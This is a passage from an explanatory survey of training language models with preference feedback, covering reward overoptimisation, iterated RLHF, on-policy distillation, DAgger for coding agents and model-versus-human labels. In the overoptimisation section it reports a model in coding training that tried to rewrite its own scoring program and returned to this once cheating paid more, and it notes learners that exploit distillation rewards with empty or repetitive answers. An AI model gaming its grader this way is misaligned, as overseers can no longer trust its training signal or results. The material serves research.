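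Christiano and colleagues explain that the agents' behaviour kept changing, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player wins very few points, which may be why the agents learned only to defend. A program generated the labels in this test from the true reward, so careless judging did not cause the failure.

A comment on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* offers another explanation. It suggests that the whole cause could be the lack of a KL penalty to keep the 2017 agents from exploiting the reward model. But those agents began with random play, so a penalty strong enough to keep them near their starting policy would also have kept them from learning the game. The objection has more force for language models, which have a much better starting point.

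### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model as the teacher and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then trained a language model to increase the smaller models' scores. As training continued, those scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

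Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, choosing the best of 6 responses gains about 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 when choosing from about 150 responses, and falls back to 0.75 when choosing from 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

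Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. If the reward model's errors were random noise, as variable as true quality and unrelated to it, half of any predicted gain would be luck. True quality would still rise, but more slowly, and α reflects this effect. True quality falls only if the reward model relies on a relationship that breaks down outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the learner keeps lengthening its answers long after this stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind mostly account for β.

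In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score a learner reached at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Controllable AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the penalty limits drift but does not repair the reward. It also describes a coding task in which a model could rewrite the program that scored it. The model tried this early and failed, then went back to solving the problems, so a check halfway through training would have found nothing wrong. It returned to cheating once that earned more reward than getting better at solving the problems.

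The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the learner directly on the comparisons. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r with τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the learner and π₀ is the starting model, so a response y has a high implied reward if the learner has become more likely to produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits the rise and fall in quality of models trained this way.

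The 2022 work had no clear rule for how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If s is the spread of true quality among responses, K the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, then, leaving out constants inside the logarithm,

gain ≤ s√(2 × min(K, log M))

The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so we cannot use them to identify anything better than the best of those responses. Once the distance from the starting model, K, exceeds log M, moving further away adds no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

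In tests with that range of comparisons, the peak gold score followed the rule closely and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. With the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well. The tests again used a large model as the teacher. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, and did not run reinforcement learning. Their theory also treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, although real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones.

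### Is the repeated loop DAgger for rewards?

The obvious remedy is to keep judging the learner as it changes:

1. Run the current learner and collect pairs of attempts.
2. Have the teacher pick the better attempt in each pair.
3. Refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. Train the learner against the new reward model, and return to 1.

As in DAgger, the teacher judges what the current learner does, and each round's labels are added to the earlier ones. Part of DAgger's proof also applies. If the refitting is no-regret, then in at least one round the reward model predicts the teacher's choices on the behaviour it led to about as well as its model class allows.

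The proof does not extend to the agent's behaviour, because good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a Pong agent produces only endless rallies. The teacher calls every pair of rallies a tie, and the reward model correctly predicts ties and reaches its lowest possible loss, yet the agent never learns to score. A DAgger teacher would have supplied the winning shot, but a teacher who only compares cannot favour one until the agent produces it by chance.

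DAgger's bound also relies on the recovery cost μ, which assumes that the teacher takes over after a mistake. A judge of finished attempts never takes over, so there is no μ to convert errors in predicted reward into lost quality. Step 4 can also change the learner's policy a lot in a single round, whereas DAgger's policies tend to change less as the data accumulate.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the loop over four rounds, with small language models as the learners and a larger reward model as the teacher. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.) In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little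 after the third round.

This agrees with a prediction by Gao and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. A second round therefore adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. More rounds do not remove the errors behind α.

The versions most like DAgger worked best. Training the reward model on all comparisons so far beat training it on the latest round alone. Much of that advantage probably came from having more data, since a mixture of old and new comparisons of constant size was only slightly better than the latest round alone. Restarting the learner from the original model in each round was also safest. Learners that continued from the previous round's policy could not recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model. In DAgger, too, each new policy is learned from the pooled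 labels rather than carried over from the previous policy.

Keeping every old comparison assumes that the teacher's preferences stay the same. *Controllable AI* describes work in which preferences drift over time, where giving old comparisons less weight comes with a guarantee and ordinary DPO gets worse. Refitting can also fail, as in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), where simply updating a reward model during training soon reduced its accuracy to near chance and left the learner worse than one trained with a fixed reward model. Updates that balanced the training data avoided this. If the teacher's judgements are systematically wrong, more rounds will only make the reward model reproduce those errors more accurately.

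### Fresh or fixed comparisons for language models

Despite these arguments, most projects collect comparisons once, from models that no longer change, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). Fixed data are cheap and reusable, and DPO can learn from any model's responses.

Experiments on this question often combine fresh responses with fresh judgements, which makes their effects hard to separate. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. One learner trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and the other trained on its own new responses, judged by a model fitted to those same comparisons. At equal KL divergence, the learner with fresh responses generally did better on all four datasets and reached a higher peak, though both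 eventually overoptimised. Training on its own responses therefore helped the learner even though the teacher provided no new information.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for fresh judgements in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model, updating both it and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. They project a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

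The algorithm had other advantages besides fresh responses. It generated 16 responses to each prompt and collected a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. It also added a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, learning collapsed after a while. A version that compared random pairs of fresh responses still did much better than training on the fixed data, so freshness probably accounts for part of the gain. All the labels came from a reward model trained on human judgements, so it is unknown how many labels the algorithm would save with actual people.

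However, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a lot from fixed comparisons, even poor ones. Tülu 3, an openly documented eight-billion-parameter model, had learned from comparisons of responses by much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues started from the same earlier version of Tülu but used no judge. They always marked the response of a three-billion-parameter model as better than that of a model half its size. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although neither small model was stronger than the learner. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly found that, for reasoning problems, pairs from weak models helped about as much as pairs from a strong one.

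For example, in a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings in the preferred response | Headings in the rejected response | Headings used afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

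Imitation moved the model toward the examples, while comparisons taught it a direction of change, which it followed far beyond them. This is why weak responses can improve a stronger model. It is also a small case of overoptimisation, since the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The fixed comparisons didn't show where to stop, but a teacher who saw one of the new responses would have noticed the problem at once.

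Geng and colleagues compared two fixed datasets, so the Tülu result does not show that fixed comparisons are as good as fresh ones. Direct comparisons suggest that the benefit of fresh data depends on the task and the stage of training. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that the learner's own responses help mostly on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the kind of comparisons a model needs changes during training.

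How far the learner moves from the starting model probably matters too. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the first round's reward model failed badly only when the learner had moved a long way, so a project that makes modest changes may manage with fixed comparisons. The project still has to find out when the learner has moved too far, which cannot be detected from the training reward. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps rising, even though other evaluations have already peaked and begun to fall. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore recommends testing the trained model without the reward model it was trained on, and looking closely at responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

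## How is interactive imitation done with language models?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The horizon T is the length of the answer, which can reach many thousands of tokens. For an agent that uses tools, researchers usually treat a whole turn as one action. In each turn, the agent reasons and then runs a command or edits a file, and the result becomes part of the next state.

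*Supervised fine-tuning* is the equivalent of behaviour cloning for language models. A teacher, often a larger model, writes answers, and the learner (usually called the student in this field) trains to predict each token of an answer from the teacher's text before it. When the learner later writes its own answers, it predicts each token from text it wrote itself, including any mistakes. If it misreads the question in its first sentence, the rest of the answer builds on the misreading, and the teacher's answers contain few examples of how to recover.

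### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's output. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes the text and a teacher model rates every token. The procedure has four steps in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company:

1. The learner answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
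2. The teacher reads each answer and gives its own probability for the same token in the same place.
3. The reward for each token is log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The updated learner then returns to step 1.

Suppose the learner has three possible tokens at some point in an answer.

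| Token | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

The learner writes A half the time, so its average reward is −0.89. The negative of this average is the *reverse KL divergence* of the learner from the teacher, which is zero only when the learner and teacher give the same probabilities. The reward for a token depends on the learner's current policy, as human scores often do. The reward for token B is +1.1 while the learner underuses it, and falls to zero once the learner also gives it a probability of 0.6. The update has the same form as COACH's, with the log ratio in place of the person's score.

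Here, a 1,000-token response gets 1,000 rewards, instead of the one it would get from a program that grades only the final answer. The ratings also take little computation, because a model can rate a whole text in a single pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes. Like TAMER, this version ignores how an action affects later rewards. Thinking Machines tried giving later rewards some weight and found no improvement.

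In one of the guide's examples, a question that looks like arithmetic asks about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The learner did the arithmetic instead. The teacher penalised the tokens at the start of the phrases that led the learner to the wrong answer, but not the answer itself, which was entirely predictable given the preceding arithmetic. The reward thus measures how well a token fits the text before it, which can differ from whether the token is correct.

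The direction of the divergence matters when the learner is too small to copy the teacher fully. *Forward KL* averages over the teacher's tokens instead of the learner's. Suppose the teacher solves half the problems of some kind by algebra and half by geometry. Forward KL heavily penalises a learner that misses either method, so a small learner may spread its probability over both methods and over text that muddles the two. Reverse KL penalises text that the teacher would be unlikely to write, so the learner can use just one method.

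### From small models to production

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, described distillation as imitation learning with an interactive teacher and adapted DAgger's idea to it. Their learners had 77 to 800 million parameters, and their teacher had about 3 billion. Training on the learner's own text improved summarising 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic problem solving 1.9 times as much. The best divergence depended on the task, and reverse KL often gave better but less varied text. The method needs learners that can already write passable answers, as these could, so that the teacher has something useful to rate.

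In the same year, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, trained learners on the log-ratio reward and found that the learners could exploit it. Adding up the rewards over an answer favoured short answers, so the learners gave empty responses. Small learners also produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Gu and colleagues corrected the rewards for length. To discourage repetition, they drew each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% learner, much like the mixture that β controls in DAgger.

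After a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so the teacher can assign a high probability to each token even though it would rarely have started repeating itself. This limits Thinking Machines' later claim that the reverse KL reward is "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would probably behave in the same way.

On-policy distillation became common in production after the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. An eight-billion-parameter model began at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison assumes that a strong teacher already exists.

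Thinking Machines achieved a similar result, raising the score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that reaching 70% through further supervised fine-tuning would take about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but that estimate extrapolates a trend well beyond the data.

In 2026, several developers used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then distilling them into one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two experts, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. Other ways of combining them often cause what the KAT-Coder report calls a see-saw effect, in which a gain in one subject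 comes with a loss in another.

These systems differ in how much information the learner gets from the teacher. Motif 3's teachers rate only the token that the learner generated, which is evaluative feedback. Beam's and Solar's teachers provide their probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which is closer to a correction because it also shows which tokens the teacher was more likely to choose.

### DAgger for software agents

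Rating tokens requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed commercial models often don't provide, but DAgger needs only the teacher's actions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train agents that fix bugs in real software projects.

The program applies DAgger's usual procedure to whole turns. Either the teacher or the learner takes each turn, and the teacher's probability of being chosen, β, falls toward zero over training. The teacher also writes its own version of every turn, which becomes the label. If the learner edits the wrong file at turn 3, the label for turn 4 shows how to recover.

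The teacher's share matters most in the early rounds, because a weak agent working alone often fails before it reaches later stages, such as testing a fix.

The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the training data came from 2,338 tasks. The table gives the share of 466 tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter learner | 8-billion-parameter learner |
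|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues call the fifth method AggreVaTe-style because the learner hands over to the teacher partway through, but unlike AggreVaTe, it doesn't use long-run costs. DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller learner and 3.6 with the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. Luck could explain part of these gaps, though the methods ranked in the same order with both learners. Reinforcement learning had fewer training tasks, so its low score is less comparable to the others.

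Other measurements fit the explanation that DAgger reduced covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured the smaller learner's reverse KL from the teacher on states the learner reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. DAgger also did better early in training, solving 20% of a 100-task subset after 3,000 samples, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. DAgger's disadvantage is that the teacher has to write a full turn for every state, which takes more computation than rating a turn the learner has already written.

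### When the teacher reads text it would not have written

Model teachers give less reliable ratings on text they would rarely write themselves, just as a human pilot gave poor labels for a drone that someone else was flying.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher finish answers that a learner had begun. As the learner's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly toward the learner's level. In principle, the teacher could have recovered easily by noticing a mistake by the learner and starting again, but its falling accuracy suggests that it often did not.

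Early ratings therefore mattered more than late ones. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the learner almost nothing. The paper's remedy gives the first token a weight of 1 and lowers the weight of later tokens as disagreement between the two models builds up. With a four-billion-parameter learner, this version was ahead by 6.9 points on AIME 2025 after ten training steps but by only 1.7 at the end, so its main benefit was faster learning.

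Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, argue that the problem also perpetuates itself, because if the teacher penalises a bad habit too weakly, the learner keeps repeating it and the next round's ratings are no better. To measure this, they had the teacher complete both the learner's partial answers and the teacher's own. By the end of training, for about 24% of prompts, a separate scoring model rated the completion of the learner's text at least 0.1 lower than the completion of the teacher's.

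They propose letting the teacher influence what the learner writes during practice. Each token comes from a mixture of the two policies:

q ∝ π_student^(1 − η) × π_teacher^η

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With η = 0 the learner writes alone, and with η = 1 the teacher does. In the three-token example, η = 0.6 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 20% and 30% to about 15%, 46% and 39%. Running both models for every token would be slow, so a third model learns to imitate the mixture and writes the practice answers. The learner still trains on the teacher's probabilities, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

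Across eight mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a four-billion-parameter learner from 28.5% to 35.4% and shortened its answers by 41%. The best competing variant reached 31.1%. A smaller learner gained only 1.5 points. Part of the larger learner's gain is due to the ordinary method doing badly in this experiment. The ordinary method's answers averaged more than 16,000 tokens on every benchmark, even the easy ones, which suggests that many continued until the program cut them off.

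*CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mixture for a different reason. If the learner rarely starts a solution the way the teacher would, it rarely reaches the states that follow from such a start, so the teacher rarely rates them. Before training, the learners diverged from the teacher 1.5 to 2.4 times as much on states the teacher reached as on states they reached themselves.

CoRD changes as little of the learner's text as possible. The learner proposes a token, and the program may replace it only if the learner gives it more probability than the mixture does. In the example, the program always keeps B and C but keeps A only 30% of the time. When it rejects A, it substitutes B 74% of the time and C otherwise. Overall it replaces 35% of the proposals, and the resulting tokens follow the mixture exactly. As the two models come to agree, replacements become rarer without a schedule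 for β.

CoRD raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 points for all six learners. In a test with one of them, training twice as long with ordinary on-policy distillation did not close the gap. Other ways of choosing replacement tokens also brought little or no benefit, though they replaced tokens at least as often. The gain therefore came from moving the learner toward the teacher's states. But CoRD has to run the teacher at every token as the learner writes, while ordinary on-policy distillation can have the teacher rate the finished text.

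Both methods reduce how much strange text the teacher sees and add states the learner would have missed, so their results do not show which effect matters more. But the results suggest that the best training states for a language model sometimes differ from those it reaches alone.

### Can teacher-written text do as well?

The strongest evidence against the need for on-policy training comes from *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026). They combined specialist teachers into one learner and compared on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning and other methods. They used two sets of teachers, one for mathematics, following instructions and database queries, and one for three agent tasks (household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries).

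With an eight-billion-parameter learner, every method recovered about 97 to 99% of the teachers' gains from their own training. On-policy distillation also had no consistent advantage on the teachers' subjects with three other learners. It took 383 GPU-hours on the first set and 416 on the second, compared with 26 and 18 for supervised fine-tuning. These figures exclude the one-time generation of the teachers' text.

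Three conditions helped supervised fine-tuning do this well:

- *A shared starting point.* The teachers and the learner began as the same model, so the learner could probably represent what the teachers had learned. In theory, interaction has no general advantage in that situation.
- *Filtered text.* The learner trained only on the teachers' successful attempts. This raised the recovery from supervised fine-tuning by 6.5 to 7 points, but had little effect on on-policy distillation.
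- *Separate tuning.* Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the size of each training update, for each method. This choice alone changed the validation score of supervised fine-tuning by up to 11.3 points, and its best rate was about five times as high as the best rate for on-policy distillation.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons with better-tuned methods and filtered text. The advantages of on-policy distillation fell from the published 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1 points, respectively. For three of the four comparisons, they tuned the methods on the same benchmarks they reported, so those results may be somewhat too favourable to both methods.

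The shared starting point did not fully explain the results. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter learner with eight-billion-parameter teachers instead of teachers its own size, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99% of the gains on the agent tasks and on-policy distillation recovered only 73%. But supervised fine-tuning lowered the learner's scores in other subjects by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. The better method therefore depends on whether the learner has to keep its other abilities.

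These results weaken the case for on-policy distillation more than the case for DAgger. Li and colleagues also filtered the teacher's text for their supervised baseline, and DAgger still did better. However, they gave all the methods the same training budget, and it is unclear whether more tuning of the baseline would have narrowed the gap.

### Correcting one token at a time

A person can also teach a language model interactively. Text has an advantage over driving because the state does not change while the person thinks about a doubtful word.

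*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an annotation tool built on this principle. The person reads the model's answer up to the first wrong token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The person repeats this until the answer is good enough. The procedure also works for agents, because the person can correct a command before the tool runs it.

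This resembles HG-DAgger with takeovers that last only a token or a few words. As in HG-DAgger, the model then continues from a state it reached with help. The tool saves each version, so every correction also provides a comparison between a rejected token and a preferred one in the same state.

In a controlled study, three people described 21 images using this tool and two common alternatives. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is under a model, so a small change in perplexity means the final answer still resembles the model's own writing.

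| Method | Median time per prompt | Mean time per prompt | Prompts with an acceptable answer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a token and continue | 330 s | 516 s | 21 | +0.9% |
| Edit the whole answer by hand | 681 s | 711 s | 21 | +36.3% |
| Rank four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 11 | −0.8% |

Early corrections saved time partly by preventing repeated errors. If an answer mentions an object that is not in the picture, an editor has to find every mention, while a single early correction usually prevents later mentions. Ranking fails when all four answers are bad, because the person can only choose among them.

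The study was small, and each method used different software, so the interface could explain some of the difference. It also measured only the annotation, not how well models trained on it performed. In records from everyday use at the developer's company, the model had generated 97.0% of the tokens in acceptable answers, while people had picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%.

### Learning from what users say next

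When people talk to a language model, their next message often shows what was wrong with its answer, even though most of them are not trying to train it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) turns these messages into rewards for individual tokens, without asking anyone for a score. The teacher is the same model after it has seen the user's reply.

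Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds a sentence, and the user complains. The program then shows the model the original question together with the complaint and calculates how likely each token of the old answer would now be. The reward is

log π(token, given the question and the reply) − log π(token, given the question)

If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "yes" from 0.4 to 0.02, the token that continues the sentence gets a reward of −3.0. The word "yes" keeps its high probability and gets little or no penalty. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher's only advantage is having seen the complaint. The method therefore depends on how well the model understands the complaint, and a user who objects to a correct answer could teach it something false.

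Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on every benchmark, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The four-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models mostly made small gains.

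Older GPT models had written the answers in these conversations, so the data was off-policy and the learner trained on users' complaints about another model's mistakes. The same algorithm can run on a model's own conversations, and in tests with simulated users, the model gradually adapted to each user's preferences.

### Explaining the mistake

A correction shows the right action but not the reason for it. In robotics, OopsieRecover used a sentence from the person to infer what the takeover was meant to fix. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations also help language-model agents, with a model rather than a person as the critic.

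In CAFT (Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning), the learner first attempts customer-service or online-shopping tasks. A 31-billion-parameter teacher model then checks every turn and writes a short critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. CAFT keeps the mistake in the text, adds a message that the action was wrong, and trains the learner to write the critique and then the corrected action. Ordinary correction instead trains the learner on the corrected action as if the mistake had never happened. After CAFT training, the learner works as an ordinary agent and isn't asked for critiques.

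CAFT outperformed training on corrected actions alone for all four learners on both kinds of task, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of that average comes from one result on the shopping tasks, where a four-billion-parameter learner reached 58.9% with CAFT and 31.6% with corrected actions alone. Without that result, the average gain is about 5.6 points.

Zeng and colleagues also trained learners on either the critiques alone or the corrected actions alone, keeping the mistake in the text in both cases. The learners trained on critiques did better in all eight comparisons, by 5.0 points on average, even though they never trained on the right action for a turn they had got wrong. This may be because a critique states the rule that the action broke, which can apply to many other situations, while a corrected action fits only one.

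Cloning the teacher's own attempts beat CAFT on the customer-service tasks with two of the three smaller learners. On the shopping tasks, it lowered the learners' success rates from 24–43% to 15–19%, because after training they kept searching until they ran out of turns. Xie and colleagues got much better results from teacher-written attempts on a similar shopping task, where the teachers had started from the same model as the learner.

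The critic had information that the learner lacked, including the correct actions and the grading criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it, the trained agents' success fell by 7.5 points on average. Detailed instructions on how to write a critique mattered less. With the extra information, the 31-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping by training on critiques of its own mistakes.

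## How closely does model feedback match human feedback, and does it train as well?

Developers who replace human feedback with a model's need to measure agreement and training effect separately. *Agreement* is how often the model picks the answer that people pick. *Training effect* is how good people find a learner trained on the model's choices. A model with modest agreement can still train a good learner if its mistakes are scattered, but even a few mistakes can produce a bad learner if they all reward the same fault.

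### How a model produces feedback

The labelling prompt given to a model judge usually contains instructions, the question, two candidate answers and a request to name the better one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Lee, Phatale and colleagues read the judge's preference from the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" and "2". These probabilities give the reward model more information than a bare choice, because they show when a decision was close. The order of the answers can sway a judge, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A 70% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label for A is 60%.

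The instructions can also include written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using such principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices help to train a reward model. People still decide what counts as good behaviour, but mainly by writing rules. Lee and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues mixed human and model preferences and did not compare the two directly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes later work in which model feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, so researchers again combined it with human feedback.

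A judge can also score one answer at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that this avoids comparing every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers, but that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Lee and colleagues used such scores directly as the reward, without a reward model. Their judge gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the program rescales the weighted average to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8 gives an average of 7.1, or a reward of about 0.36. This method always judges the learner's current answers, so it avoids the problem of a reward model fitted to older behaviour, but the judge has to run on every answer during training.

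### What counts as good agreement

A model judge's rate of agreement with people means little without the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 75% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person on 75%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by being more consistent.

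Many papers don't report the human figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with safety tests in mental health, cites a review that found that most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback give no such statistics in their methods sections.

### The first careful comparison

Lee and colleagues compared human and model feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue and giving harmless ones. The learner was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge, which supplied the model feedback, was the largest. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on the judge's labels for the same dataset, then used each reward model to train a learner. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The baseline is the learner before reinforcement learning.

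| Measurement | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% | – |
| Model feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% | – |
| Model feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% | – |
| Harmless answers from the baseline | – | – | 64% |
| Harmless answers after human feedback | – | – | 76% |
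| Harmless answers after model feedback | – | – | 88% |

The differences between human and model feedback were not statistically significant for summaries and helpful dialogue, but model feedback was clearly better for harmlessness. Training on either kind of feedback produced longer summaries, which raters tend to like. Adjusting for length lowered the summaries' win rates over the baseline to 61% for human feedback and 59% for model feedback.

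Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs of summaries where the human labeller had been confident, and these are probably easier. Its 78% agreement therefore can't be compared directly with the 73–77% at which people agree with each other on that dataset.

Agreement with people was also a poor guide to how well a model's labels trained a learner. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, about 15 points less than the largest. Yet learners trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on the largest model's labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also compared labels from two prompts. The reward model trained on the first set predicted held-out human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the learner trained on the second set in 59% of comparisons.

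People preferred summaries from a learner trained on direct scores 60% of the time over summaries from one trained with a reward model built on the small judge's labels. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the untrained learner, and the trained learner beat the baseline 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve from its own judgements, at least on a task where it can recognise answers better than those it usually writes.

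Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Adding model labels to human labels gave no measurable improvement over human labels alone.

### Cheaper labels with less noise

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result for model feedback. They used OpenAI models to simulate crowdworkers who compare answers to general instructions. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, while a fourth person did so on 66%. Simulated labels cost $12 per 1,000, compared with $300 for human labels.

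The judge could still improve a lot despite the near tie. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, a fourth person would match the majority of three others 67% of the time, while a judge that always picked the answer most people prefer would match it 84% of the time.

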